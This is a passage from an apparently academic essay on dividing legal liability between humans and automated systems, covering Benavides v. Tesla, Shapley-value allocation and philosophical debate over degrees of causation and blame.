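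The objection is stronger when the defendants are liable on different grounds. A user is normally liable for negligence, which concerns how a person behaved. A manufacturer may be strictly liable for a defective product, which means it pays even if it took reasonable care. *Daly v. General Motors*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1978, concerned a driver who was thrown from his car when a door came open in a crash. General Motors wanted the jury to consider that he had not worn his seat belt and had allegedly been drinking. Opponents said that jurors could not compare a person's carelessness with a defect in a door latch. The majority let juries make the comparison, reasoning that dividing the loss fairly mattered more than theoretical consistency.

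The Institute concedes in its commentary that negligence, intentional wrongdoing and strict liability cannot be precisely compared, but argues that jurors do not have to do so. Jurors consider the factors and assign shares of responsibility by judging the parties relative to each other, which requires no common unit. Courts make similar judgments whenever they weigh a product's safety against its usefulness.

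People can agree that a drunk driver deserves more of the blame than a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb without looking, and that is enough to justify asking juries to compare fault. It is a much weaker justification for the precision of their answers. If no procedure leads from the evidence to 27% or 40%, nobody can show that either number is a mistake, and an appeal court will normally ask only whether a reasonable jury could have chosen it. Two juries hearing the same evidence could differ by a third of the award and both be upheld.

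### Benavides v. Tesla

The leading American verdict on a harm that a human and an automated system caused together came from a federal court in Miami in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had Autopilot on, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left it steering the car.

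He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended in a T-junction. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

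McGee told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that it was his job to stop at the sign, and the parties agreed that the crash could have been avoided or mitigated if he had done so. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what the company had allowed. Its manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot running. Tesla recorded this and did not significantly restrict his use. The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

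- geofencing, which would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road
- a camera to check whether the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, since his foot was on the accelerator the whole time and no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Part of this argument is weak, because a design defect can be a cause alongside a driver's recklessness. But Tesla had a serious point about what would have happened without Autopilot. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers without it had run that same stop sign. If he would have done the same thing in an ordinary car, making Autopilot unavailable on that road would have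 saved nobody. The theory that the car should have braked for the Tahoe avoids this problem, but Tesla claimed that no manufacturer offered such braking at the time.

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million of that was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.57 million in compensatory damages, which make up for losses. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, bringing its total to about $243 million.

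McGee was not a defendant. A trade-site report headed *Benavides v. Tesla* noted that he had already settled with the victims. The jury still assigned him a percentage of the fault, which Florida allows for people outside the lawsuit. Since 2006 the state has generally made each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla does not owe the other $86.43 million, and the victims have only whatever McGee paid to settle. Under full joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for all $129 million, less any credit for the settlement. California's rule would also have left Tesla owing $42.57 million, since Tesla described the compensatory award as purely for non-economic harm. The bars on recovery by victims at fault made no difference, because the jury assigned no fault to either victim.

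The jury assigned no share of fault to Autopilot itself, so the software's failure to warn or brake counts only as part of Tesla's 33%. Jurors do not have to explain their numbers, so nobody can tell how much of that share reflects the missing camera, the missing geofence or the warnings. The split is easy enough to defend under section 8 because McGee's conduct was reckless and came last, while Tesla had months of data on his misuse of the system. A share of 20% or 45% for Tesla would have been equally easy to defend.

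Tesla also complained that jurors had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and the company's handling of the crash data. Such evidence can influence a percentage without anyone being able to detect it. Some evidence about a company's attitude is legitimate, though, because jurors are supposed to consider awareness of a risk and indifference to it under section 8.

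### The appeal, and the cases that never reached a jury

In a decision made public on February 20, 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (Jenkins, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes her view that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

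One issue on appeal is whether Tesla's 33% share of fault should lower the cap on punitive damages. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that she should have used Tesla's own $42.57 million, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million. The Chamber cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the defendant's half of the $300,000 in compensatory damages. The Chamber adds that, under the judge's approach, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

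Each percentage point of responsibility assigned to Tesla adds $1.29 million to the compensatory damages it owes and, if the Chamber is right about the cap, $3.87 million to the maximum punitive damages. Tesla also hopes to have the punitive damages removed altogether. In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, which the Chamber describes as nearly identical.

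Few other verdicts exist to compare with this one. The jury in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but the plaintiff in that case was a driver who had been drinking, while the Key Largo victims were bystanders. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial, and has since counted at least four more Autopilot suits that the company settled. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports another settlement, over the death of Johna Story. A Tesla running the company's more advanced system hit her in Arizona in 2023 while she was directing traffic around an earlier accident.

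The terms of the Story settlement are secret, and a settlement need not include percentages. Tesla has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, so those that reach a jury may be unusually favourable to it. A lawyer advising the payments firm would have one prominent example, a 67 to 33 split in a car crash case, which could still be overturned on appeal.

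## How does the Shapley value divide a harm?

A Shapley division follows from a formula once someone has settled the facts, so anyone can check it, unlike the 67 to 33 split in *Benavides*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide proceeds among the people who earned them together. Ferey and Dehez apply it to harm by replacing the earners with wrongdoers and the proceeds with the victim's loss.

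### Potential damage and orders of arrival

The formula uses the potential damage v(S) for each coalition S, meaning any subset of the contributors. This is the loss that would have occurred if only the members of S had acted wrongly and everyone else had behaved properly. The value for the full group is the actual loss, and the values for smaller coalitions are hypothetical. The empty coalition, in which nobody acts wrongly, has a potential damage of zero.

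In the payments case, the contributors are the firm, through its clerk, and the software company, through its agent. Neither the wrong draft nor the hasty approval would have caused a loss alone, but together they cost the client $84,000.

A contributor's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the loss grows when that contributor joins. The clerk's hasty approval adds $84,000 if the wrong draft is already there and nothing if it is not. Neither figure is a better measure of the clerk's contribution than the other, so the Shapley value averages them. It is the mean of a contributor's marginal contributions across every possible order in which the contributors could be added one at a time. Here there are only two orders. The firm adds $84,000 when it arrives second and nothing when it arrives first, so its average is $42,000, and so is the software company's. The orders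 are used only for the calculation and have nothing to do with who acted first on the day.

The but-for test uses only one of these figures, the amount an act adds when everyone else has already arrived. That amount is zero for each of the two campfires. But whichever fire arrives first adds the whole loss, so each camper's average is half the value of the lodge.

In symbols, contributor i's share is

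φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that includes i, s is the number of members in S, and n is the number of contributors. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the other members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after i. The second is i's marginal contribution to S. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on assigning responsibility for the answers to database queries, derives this kind of formula from the average by grouping the orders that put the same contributors ahead of i.

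### Three firms and a salmon pond

Ferey and Dehez give an example of pollution. Someone raises salmon in a pond, and the fish die if the pond holds more than 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 carelessly pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. No firm could have killed the fish alone. Firm 1 could have done it with either of the others, but firms 2 and 3 together poured in only 60 units.

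| Order of arrival | Units in the pond after each arrival | Firm that makes the dose lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50, 80, 110 | Firm 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 50, 80, 110 | Firm 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30, 80, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30, 80, 110 | Firm 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 60, 110 | Firm 1 |

Firm 1 makes the dose lethal in four of the six orders and each of the others does so in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the fish were worth $60,000, firm 1 would owe $40,000 and the other two $10,000 each. The formula gives the same result. Firm 1 turns a harmless dose into a lethal one in the coalitions {1,2} and {1,3}, weighted 1/6 each, and in the full group, weighted 1/3. Firm 2 does so only in {1,2}.

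The but-for test would count only firm 1 as a cause, and the NESS test would count all three firms without ranking them. The Shapley value does rank them, but their shares are not proportional to the amount of chemical each poured in. Firm 1 poured in 45% of it and bears 67% of the loss. Its share would be the same for any amount from 46 to 75 units, because the same coalitions would have been lethal. At 76 units, firm 1 could have killed the fish by itself. Firms 2 and 3 would then owe nothing, since adding their 60 units would never change whether the fish died. One firm's bill can therefore fall from $10,000 to zero because another firm polluted more. Puppe, who denies that a small dose is a cause beside a dose that was sufficient by itself, could accept this result, but Wright could not.

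The same article describes a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10 units, and three people have carelessly left weights on the bridge. A left 6 units, B left 3 and C left 3. With the train on the bridge, A's weight alone was enough to collapse it, and so was the combined weight left by B and C. Averaging over the six possible orders gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, the same shares as in the pond case. Firm 1 was necessary for the harm but not sufficient, while A was sufficient but not necessary. A court might well think this difference matters, but it does not affect the shares.

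### Four axioms, one of them doubtful

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Ferey and Dehez match each of them with a principle of tort law:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss. The victim gets full compensation and no more.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any coalition owes nothing. A driver speeding on a distant highway while Paul's car rolls over the edge has done something wrong, but has not caused this loss.
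- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amounts to every coalition owe the same, so the law treats equals equally.
- Additivity: a contributor's share of two losses taken together is the sum of its shares of each. Ferey and Dehez connect this with the Restatement's first step, dividing the harm by causation.

Additivity is the least obvious axiom. Ferey and Dehez defend it with an example of two fish farms. Suppose A and B are responsible for destroying one farm, B and C are responsible for destroying another, and each farm was worth $60,000. If each loss is divided separately, A pays $30,000, B pays $60,000 and C pays $30,000. It would be odd if these amounts changed because one judge heard both claims in a single trial. This argument is convincing for separate farms, but the axiom covers much more than such cases.

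The pond's potential damages equal those from an imaginary $60,000 loss that requires firms 1 and 2, plus those from one that requires firms 1 and 3, minus those from one that requires all three. By symmetry, the firms required for each loss split it equally. Firm 1 is therefore assigned $30,000 + $30,000 − $20,000 = $40,000, and firms 2 and 3 are each assigned $30,000 − $20,000 = $10,000. Additivity produces firm 1's 2/3 share by treating one pond as a sum of losses that nobody suffered, one of them negative. Someone who accepts additivity for the two farms has no obvious reason to accept it here.

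Without additivity, the other three axioms allow many different divisions. The nucleolus, another standard rule in cooperative game theory, satisfies all three and makes the worst-treated coalition's complaint as small as possible. In the pond example, it would charge firm 1 the full $60,000. Ferey and Dehez say such a division "could hardly be considered fair", and many people would agree.

Ferey and Dehez, in their article on successive harms, prefer a different proof of the Shapley value, by the economist Peyton Young, who replaced additivity and the null player axiom with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, a party's share cannot fall if its marginal contributions do not fall, whatever happens to anyone else's. Monotonicity suits a measure of causation quite well but suits comparative fault badly, because jurors judge the parties relative to each other. A driver's percentage can fall when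 evidence emerges that the manufacturer behaved worse than first thought, even though the driver's own conduct has not changed.

### Adding fault through weights

Symmetry also gives the clerk and the software company equal shares because their marginal contributions are equal, even if one was far more at fault. A weighted Shapley value can reflect a difference in fault by giving each contributor a weight. An order then counts for more in the average when heavily weighted contributors arrive late in it. In the payments case, the whole loss falls on whoever arrives second. If a jury holds the software company two-thirds responsible, the order in which the company arrives second counts for two-thirds of the average, and the company owes $56,000.

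Ferey and Dehez apply this to successive harms, in which one wrongdoer injures a victim and later ones make the injury worse. Call the damage that each wrongdoer adds d₁, d₂ and d₃. With equal weights, the three owe:

- first wrongdoer: d₁ + ½d₂ + ⅓d₃
- second wrongdoer: ½d₂ + ⅓d₃
- third wrongdoer: ⅓d₃

The first injurer pays towards all three injuries because the later ones would not have happened without the initial one. Nobody pays for damage that occurred before they acted. With unequal weights, those who share a layer of damage divide it in proportion to their weights.

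The weighted value matches the Restatement's two steps because dividing the harm by causation supplies the potential damages and the jury's percentages supply the weights. In the example with the firm's extra $6,000 mistake, the firm's wrongs alone would have cost the client $6,000, the software company's alone nothing, and both together $90,000. With weights of one-third and two-thirds, the shares are the same as under the two steps.

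An English case followed the same pattern. Mrs Webb tripped on Barclays Bank's badly maintained forecourt and injured her leg. Doctors at an NHS trust then negligently advised her to have it amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. In 2001 the Court of Appeal put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the loss from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, and the trust for the other 75%. According to the case summary *Webb v Barclays Bank Plc and Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust* (2001), the lack of evidence from the doctors made the division difficult. The resulting shares, about £81,947 for the bank and £84,006 for the trust, are the weighted Shapley values for weights of 25% and 75%.

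The match is less impressive than it sounds, because it would have held just as well if the judges had blamed the bank for 5% of the amputation, or 95%. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) proposed that each wrongdoer, and each group of them, should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added. For successive harms, every division within those limits is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. The theory explains why the bank alone had to pay for the fall, but not why its share of the amputation was 25%.

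The limits also do not carry over to overdetermined harms. At the pond, firms 2 and 3 each added nothing to what the other two had done, so under the limits neither should pay anything and firm 1 should pay for everything. The ordinary Shapley value, which assigns shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, therefore breaks a rule that its own advocates offered as a basic test of fairness. With the two campfires, no division satisfies the limits, as Ferey and Dehez acknowledge.

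They say that judges use this logic implicitly, but none of the judgments they discuss contains a calculation of Shapley values. European competition law may come closest to requiring one. Under a 2014 EU directive, cartel members are jointly and severally liable to customers who overpaid, and a member that pays can recover from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) points out that the directive leaves the criteria to national law and mentions turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possibilities.

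Napel and Welter, in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, propose the Shapley value instead, with v(S) as the loss the customer would have suffered if only the firms in S had colluded. In a cartel of two, each firm owes half, whatever their sizes, because either one could have restored competition by refusing to join. In larger cartels, the shares depend on which firms would have competed most closely. In one example, three firms have identical costs and equal basic demand, but firms 1 and 2 are close rivals and firm 3 is a more distant one. Unlike any division by market share, the Shapley value assigns firm 3 only 29.8% of the overcharge to its own customers and the other two 35.1% each, because the end of competition between those two did most to raise firm 3's price.

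Applying the Shapley value to a cartel requires estimating what prices would have been under every possible smaller cartel. Napel and Welter suggest adapting the simulations that economists already use to assess mergers, and using weighted values for ringleaders. No court is known to have adopted their proposal.

### What the others would have done

Every potential damage except the actual loss depends on a baseline, which is an assumption about how the missing contributors behaved. Ferey and Dehez assume that they behaved lawfully. Napel and Welter do the same, and let a firm outside the cartel set its prices to its own advantage. Computer scientists have tried other baselines. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) measures blame by how far a group of agents fell short of the best available policy. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual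 Shapley Credit Assignment*, use Shapley values to work out which of an AI agent's actions earned its reward and which results were luck. Their three possible baselines are random behaviour, a fixed reference policy and whatever the same agent usually does.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with outcomes that depend partly on chance. Under a condition they adapt from the NESS test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if some group's behaviour leaves the outcome avoidable, but adding the agent's behaviour makes it certain. They measure how responsible the agent is with a Shapley value in which v(S) is the probability of the outcome when the members of S do what they did and everyone else acts to make it as unlikely as possible.

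In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If a car brakes, it may slide through anyway: car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. They crash if both enter the junction. Suppose that neither brakes, so a crash is certain. The potential damages are:

- neither car at fault: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance that both brake and both slide
- only car 1 fails to brake: 0.6, the chance that car 2 slides
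- only car 2 fails to brake: 0.2, the chance that car 1 slides
- neither brakes: 1

If car 1 arrives first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it to 1. If car 2 arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 adds the remaining 0.8. Car 1's average contribution is (0.48 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.64, and car 2's is (0.08 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is assigned to neither car because the crash could have happened even if both had braked.

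Car 1 bears more because it had a better chance of avoiding the crash. Its brakes would have stopped it four times out of five, whereas car 2 would probably have slid into the junction even if it had braked. On a court's usual standard of proof, more likely than not, the but-for test would count car 1's failure to brake as a cause but not car 2's, while the Shapley value at least gives car 2 some share.

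The result looks worse if car 2 slides because its owner let the tyres go bald. Bad maintenance then lowers the owner's share, and the owner of the well-kept car pays for the difference. The remedy is to change the baseline, so that a car 2 that behaves properly has sound tyres and slides only as often as car 1. Mu and Najib's formula then gives each car 0.48. Other baselines move the figures further:

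| Assumed behaviour of a car outside the coalition | Car 1 | Car 2 | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It brakes (Mu and Najib) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| It brakes, and both cars have sound tyres | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| It came slowly enough to be sure of stopping | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| It brakes or not, at random | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| It does what it usually does, and neither car ever brakes here | 0 | 0 | 1 |

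The facts of the crash are the same in every row. The last row uses the baseline that Li and colleagues use to train their agents. It measures whether an action did better or worse than what the agent usually does. That makes sense for training, but it would be a perverse rule for compensation, because a car that always ignores the junction would never be responsible for a crash there.

Acting to minimise the harm is also more than the law demands. A clerk trying to minimise the chance of a wrong payment would telephone every payee, and a software company with the same aim might never release the agent. Courts require reasonable care, so their baseline would be a clerk who compares the account numbers and a company that tests its product properly. Lawful conduct also has a technical advantage as a baseline because it stays the same whichever harm is in question. In Mu and Najib's model, the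 absent agents may act differently to avoid one outcome than to avoid another, so shares for two outcomes are guaranteed to add up to the share for at least one of them happening only under extra conditions.

Mu and Najib's two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose car 1 does not brake, and car 2 brakes but slides. The crash had a probability of 0.6, so no group's behaviour made it certain, and car 1 fails the NESS-style condition. But its Shapley degree is 0.48. The condition goes wrong here as Wright's test does with the bomb and the radioactive element, and the Shapley degree seems the better guide.

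The part left to chance is awkward for a court. If the crash cost $100,000, the two cars would owe $64,000 and $24,000, and the victim would bear $12,000 although both cars were at fault. Courts do sometimes subtract a loss that would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 New Hampshire case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy falling from a bridge grabbed wires that the company had negligently left exposed, and the current killed him. The company owed only what his prospects were worth once he had begun to fall. But the boy was actually falling, whereas the 0.12 is the chance of an event that never occurred, since neither car tried to brake.

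The baseline matters just as much to the payments firm. The even split of $42,000 each assumes that a careful clerk would have caught the wrong account number. Suppose instead that the error was well disguised, and a careful clerk would have missed one like it a quarter of the time. The wrong draft alone then has an expected loss of $21,000, so the software company's share rises to $52,500 and the firm's falls to $31,500. If a human bookkeeper in the agent's place would also have made such errors sometimes, the firm's share would rise again. The firm's lawyers would therefore want evidence on how often careful people catch such errors, while the software company's lawyers would want evidence on how often people make them.

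## Can one cause contribute more than another?

In the salmon pond case, the Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the loss to firm 1 and one-sixth to firm 2, which treats firm 1 as four times as much of a cause. The NESS test counts both firms as causes and does not measure degree. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a share of causation measures anything, and a judge who thinks it does not has little reason to follow the Shapley figures.

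### All or nothing

Wright (1988), in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes*, defended joint and several liability on the ground that a wrongful act either was a cause of an injury or was not. A defendant whose carelessness was a cause of an indivisible loss is responsible for all of it. A jury that puts one-third of the fault on the payments firm is comparing the firm with the software company so that the two can divide the damages between them. It is not finding that the firm caused a third of the lost $84,000.

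In *More of a Cause?*, Sartorio (2020) reached a similar view by considering the ethics of war, where some writers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio objects that a contribution can be measured, equally plausibly, by how close it comes to being enough for the effect or by how close it comes to being indispensable. These measures can conflict, as Sartorio shows in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* with the example of a bean dish. Black beans make up much of the dish but could have been replaced by any other beans, while nothing could replace the small amount of cilantro. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which ingredient contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

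The payments firm could face the same conflict. Suppose it could have bought any of several drafting agents, all prone to the same mistake, but only one clerk had authority to approve transfers. The agent did most of the work of misdirecting the money, but a rival product would have done the same. The clerk only clicked once to approve the transfer, but the money could not have left without that approval.

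Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) apply the point to their own article in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They imagine that one author supplied the guiding idea and did almost no work, another spent the most hours on replaceable tasks such as the bibliography, and a third wrote most of the words. Anyone who asks which author contributed more has to specify the kind of contribution, such as ideas, hours or words.

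They also argue that degrees of causation are unnecessary. Whatever makes one act seem more of a cause than another, such as a higher probability of harm, can directly justify a larger share of responsibility. In an example they take from Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but a drop of Z's evaporates. X is more culpable than Z because X caused more pollution, and there is no need to add that X was more of a cause of it.

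American courts can mostly work like this, since they use fault to divide only the losses that they cannot divide by causation. Degrees of causation would be most useful for those indivisible losses, such as the $84,000.

### Degrees of contribution

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman agrees that causation is all or nothing but thinks that one cause can contribute more than another. On his view, as Baron and colleagues describe it, the causes of an event produce it together, much as Alice and Bob might surround a tree together. It would be odd to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she could have contributed more to surrounding it.

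Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close the cause came to being sufficient for the effect. On this measure, lightning contributes more to a forest fire than oxygen does, because forests always contain oxygen but rarely burn. A measure based on necessity would rank oxygen higher if a careless smoker might well have started the fire without the lightning.

In a 2017 article on partial liability, Kaiserman argued that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongs contributed to the loss. If the software company is bankrupt, Wright would let the client collect the whole award from the firm, but under Kaiserman's principle the firm would owe only its own share.

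Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, thinks that causation comes in degrees, so the law need only "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution". Baron and colleagues describe Moore's scale as depending roughly on time, with a cause counting for more the closer it is to the effect. Such a scale would favor AI developers, because they always train and test a system before a user clicks anything. The clerk would be more of a cause than the software company, even if the company had known about the fault for months.

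### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, accept that a single finding of causation does not come in degrees. In one of their examples, a committee needs 51 votes to pass a proposal. One member with 35 votes and another with 20 support it, and everyone else votes against. The member with 35 votes is no more a cause of the proposal passing than the member with 20, since the proposal needs both.

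Causes can differ in how much they contribute when more than one combination of the acts that took place would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a payments firm receives an invoice with the wrong account number through nobody's fault. A transfer goes out if the clerk approves it and at least one of two checking agents, sold by different companies, clears it. The clerk approves this one without looking, both agents clear it, and $84,000 goes to the wrong account. The clerk's approval was necessary for the loss, but neither agent's clearance was, because the other agent's would have been enough.

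Three sets of acts were sufficient for the harm: the clerk's with agent A's, the clerk's with agent B's, and all three together. An act is critical in a set if the set would not be sufficient without it. The clerk's act is critical in all three sets. Agent A's act is critical only when paired with the clerk's, because in the largest set the acts of the clerk and agent B are sufficient without it. The same reasoning applies to agent B. The clerk therefore has three of the five critical roles, so Braham and van Hees would give the clerk 3/5 and each agent 1/5.

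Many versions of the NESS test consider only minimal sets, which contain nothing unnecessary. This excludes the set with both agents, so the clerk has two of the four remaining roles and a share of 1/2. The restriction changes the number of roles but not which acts are causes, because any act that is critical in a larger set also belongs to some minimal set.

Braham and van Hees reject the minimal count because of the shares it gives in a different committee, which chooses an option if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do. All five vote for it. Member 1 forms a minimal set alone, while each of the others belongs to three minimal sets. The minimal count gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although member 1 could have achieved alone what would have taken three of them. If all critical roles count, member 1's share is 11/23 and each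 of the others' is 3/23.

Both counts match indices of voting power. The normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index counts all critical roles, and an index devised by Manfred Holler counts only those in minimal sets. The Shapley value uses the same roles as the Penrose–Banzhaf index but weights them unequally, according to how many orders of arrival produce them. The clerk's role in the set of three has a weight of 1/3, and its roles in the two pairs have weights of 1/6 each, totalling 2/3. Braham and van Hees decline to use the Shapley value because they doubt additivity. They argue that combining two situations produces a new causal structure, and that there is no reason to expect an actor's share in it to depend only on its shares in the old ones.

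They also count acts instead of actors. If three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed the fish, each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 takes over firm 3's business and pours in both toxins, its share becomes 2/3, whereas counting firms would give it 1/2. They treat amounts of a single toxin the same way, dividing each discharge into equal units. If one litre is lethal, a firm that pours in two litres has a share of 4/5 and a firm that pours in half a litre has 1/5. Wright accepts this division, but Puppe does not. In the salmon pond case, it would make shares proportional to the amounts, so firm 1's share would fall from 67% to 45%.

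### How far an act was from being necessary

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the act a but-for cause. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is a but-for cause, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make any one vote a but-for cause, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

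These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Each of the six winning votes in the close election has a degree of 1. In the case with two checking agents, the clerk has a degree of 1. Each agent has a degree of 1/2, because its clearance would have been decisive if the other had refused. The three degrees add up to 2.

| Rule | Clerk | Each checking agent | Member 1 | Each other member |
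|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| All critical roles | 3/5 | 1/5 | 11/23 | 3/23 |
| Minimal sets only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the committee where member 1's vote alone is enough to choose an option, Chockler and Halpern's rule assigns each member a responsibility of 1/3. Two other members would have had to switch before member 1's vote became decisive. For any other member's vote to become decisive, member 1 and one more member would have had to switch. The rule depends only on how many changes would make an act necessary, so an act gets no extra responsibility for being sufficient.

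Halpern calls the definition "naive" and suggests alternatives. Under one, responsibility would halve with each change needed, so a voter in the 11–0 election would have a degree of 1/32. Under another, it would depend on how many different changes would make the act decisive. Suppose one voter casts 8 votes for the winner and another casts 3, and voters may split their votes. Under the original definition, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, and would still have 1/2 if they cast one vote and the other voter cast 1,000. Under the second alternative, the smaller voter's degree in the 8–3 case would be 3/8, because only three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's votes would make the smaller voter decisive.

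### Blame, belief and the human reviewer

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting. In Halpern's example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

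If the clerk in the original transfer case believed that one draft in 200 had a wrong account number, the degree of blame for approving a draft unchecked would be 0.005. If the firm had warned the clerk that the figure was one in 20, the degree of blame would be 0.05. The degree of responsibility for the lost $84,000 is 1 in both cases. Halpern notes that in legal arguments, what an agent should have known may matter more than what the agent knew.

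Meir Friedenberg and Halpern extended blame to groups in 2019. They first assign each group a degree of blame, relative to a probability distribution over the ways the harm might come about. This degree depends on how far the group could have prevented the harm, not on how much harm it would have done alone. They then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the members. In the example with the two checking agents, the clerk alone could have prevented the loss, while the agents could have prevented it only together. If everyone knew the facts and prevention cost nothing, the shares would again be 2/3 for the clerk and 1/6 for each agent.

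In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley values can put the most blame on whoever contributes most to a shared task. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They define the blameworthiness of using such a system as the increase in the probability of a wrong decision compared with a person deciding alone, or zero if there is no increase, and then discount it for the cost the system saves. If a system gets 5% of cases wrong and people working alone get 3% wrong, the blameworthiness before the discount is 0.02.

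For a particular mistake, they ask whether a person deciding alone would have made it too:

- If not, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the mechanism for referring cases.
- If so, and the AI referred the case, it falls on the person who decided.
- If so, and the AI did not refer the case, it falls on the AI and the designer, although a referral would have changed nothing.

Qi and colleagues defend the last rule by arguing that a responsible AI should always consider whether to ask for help. This is a standard of conduct and does not depend on what the AI caused.

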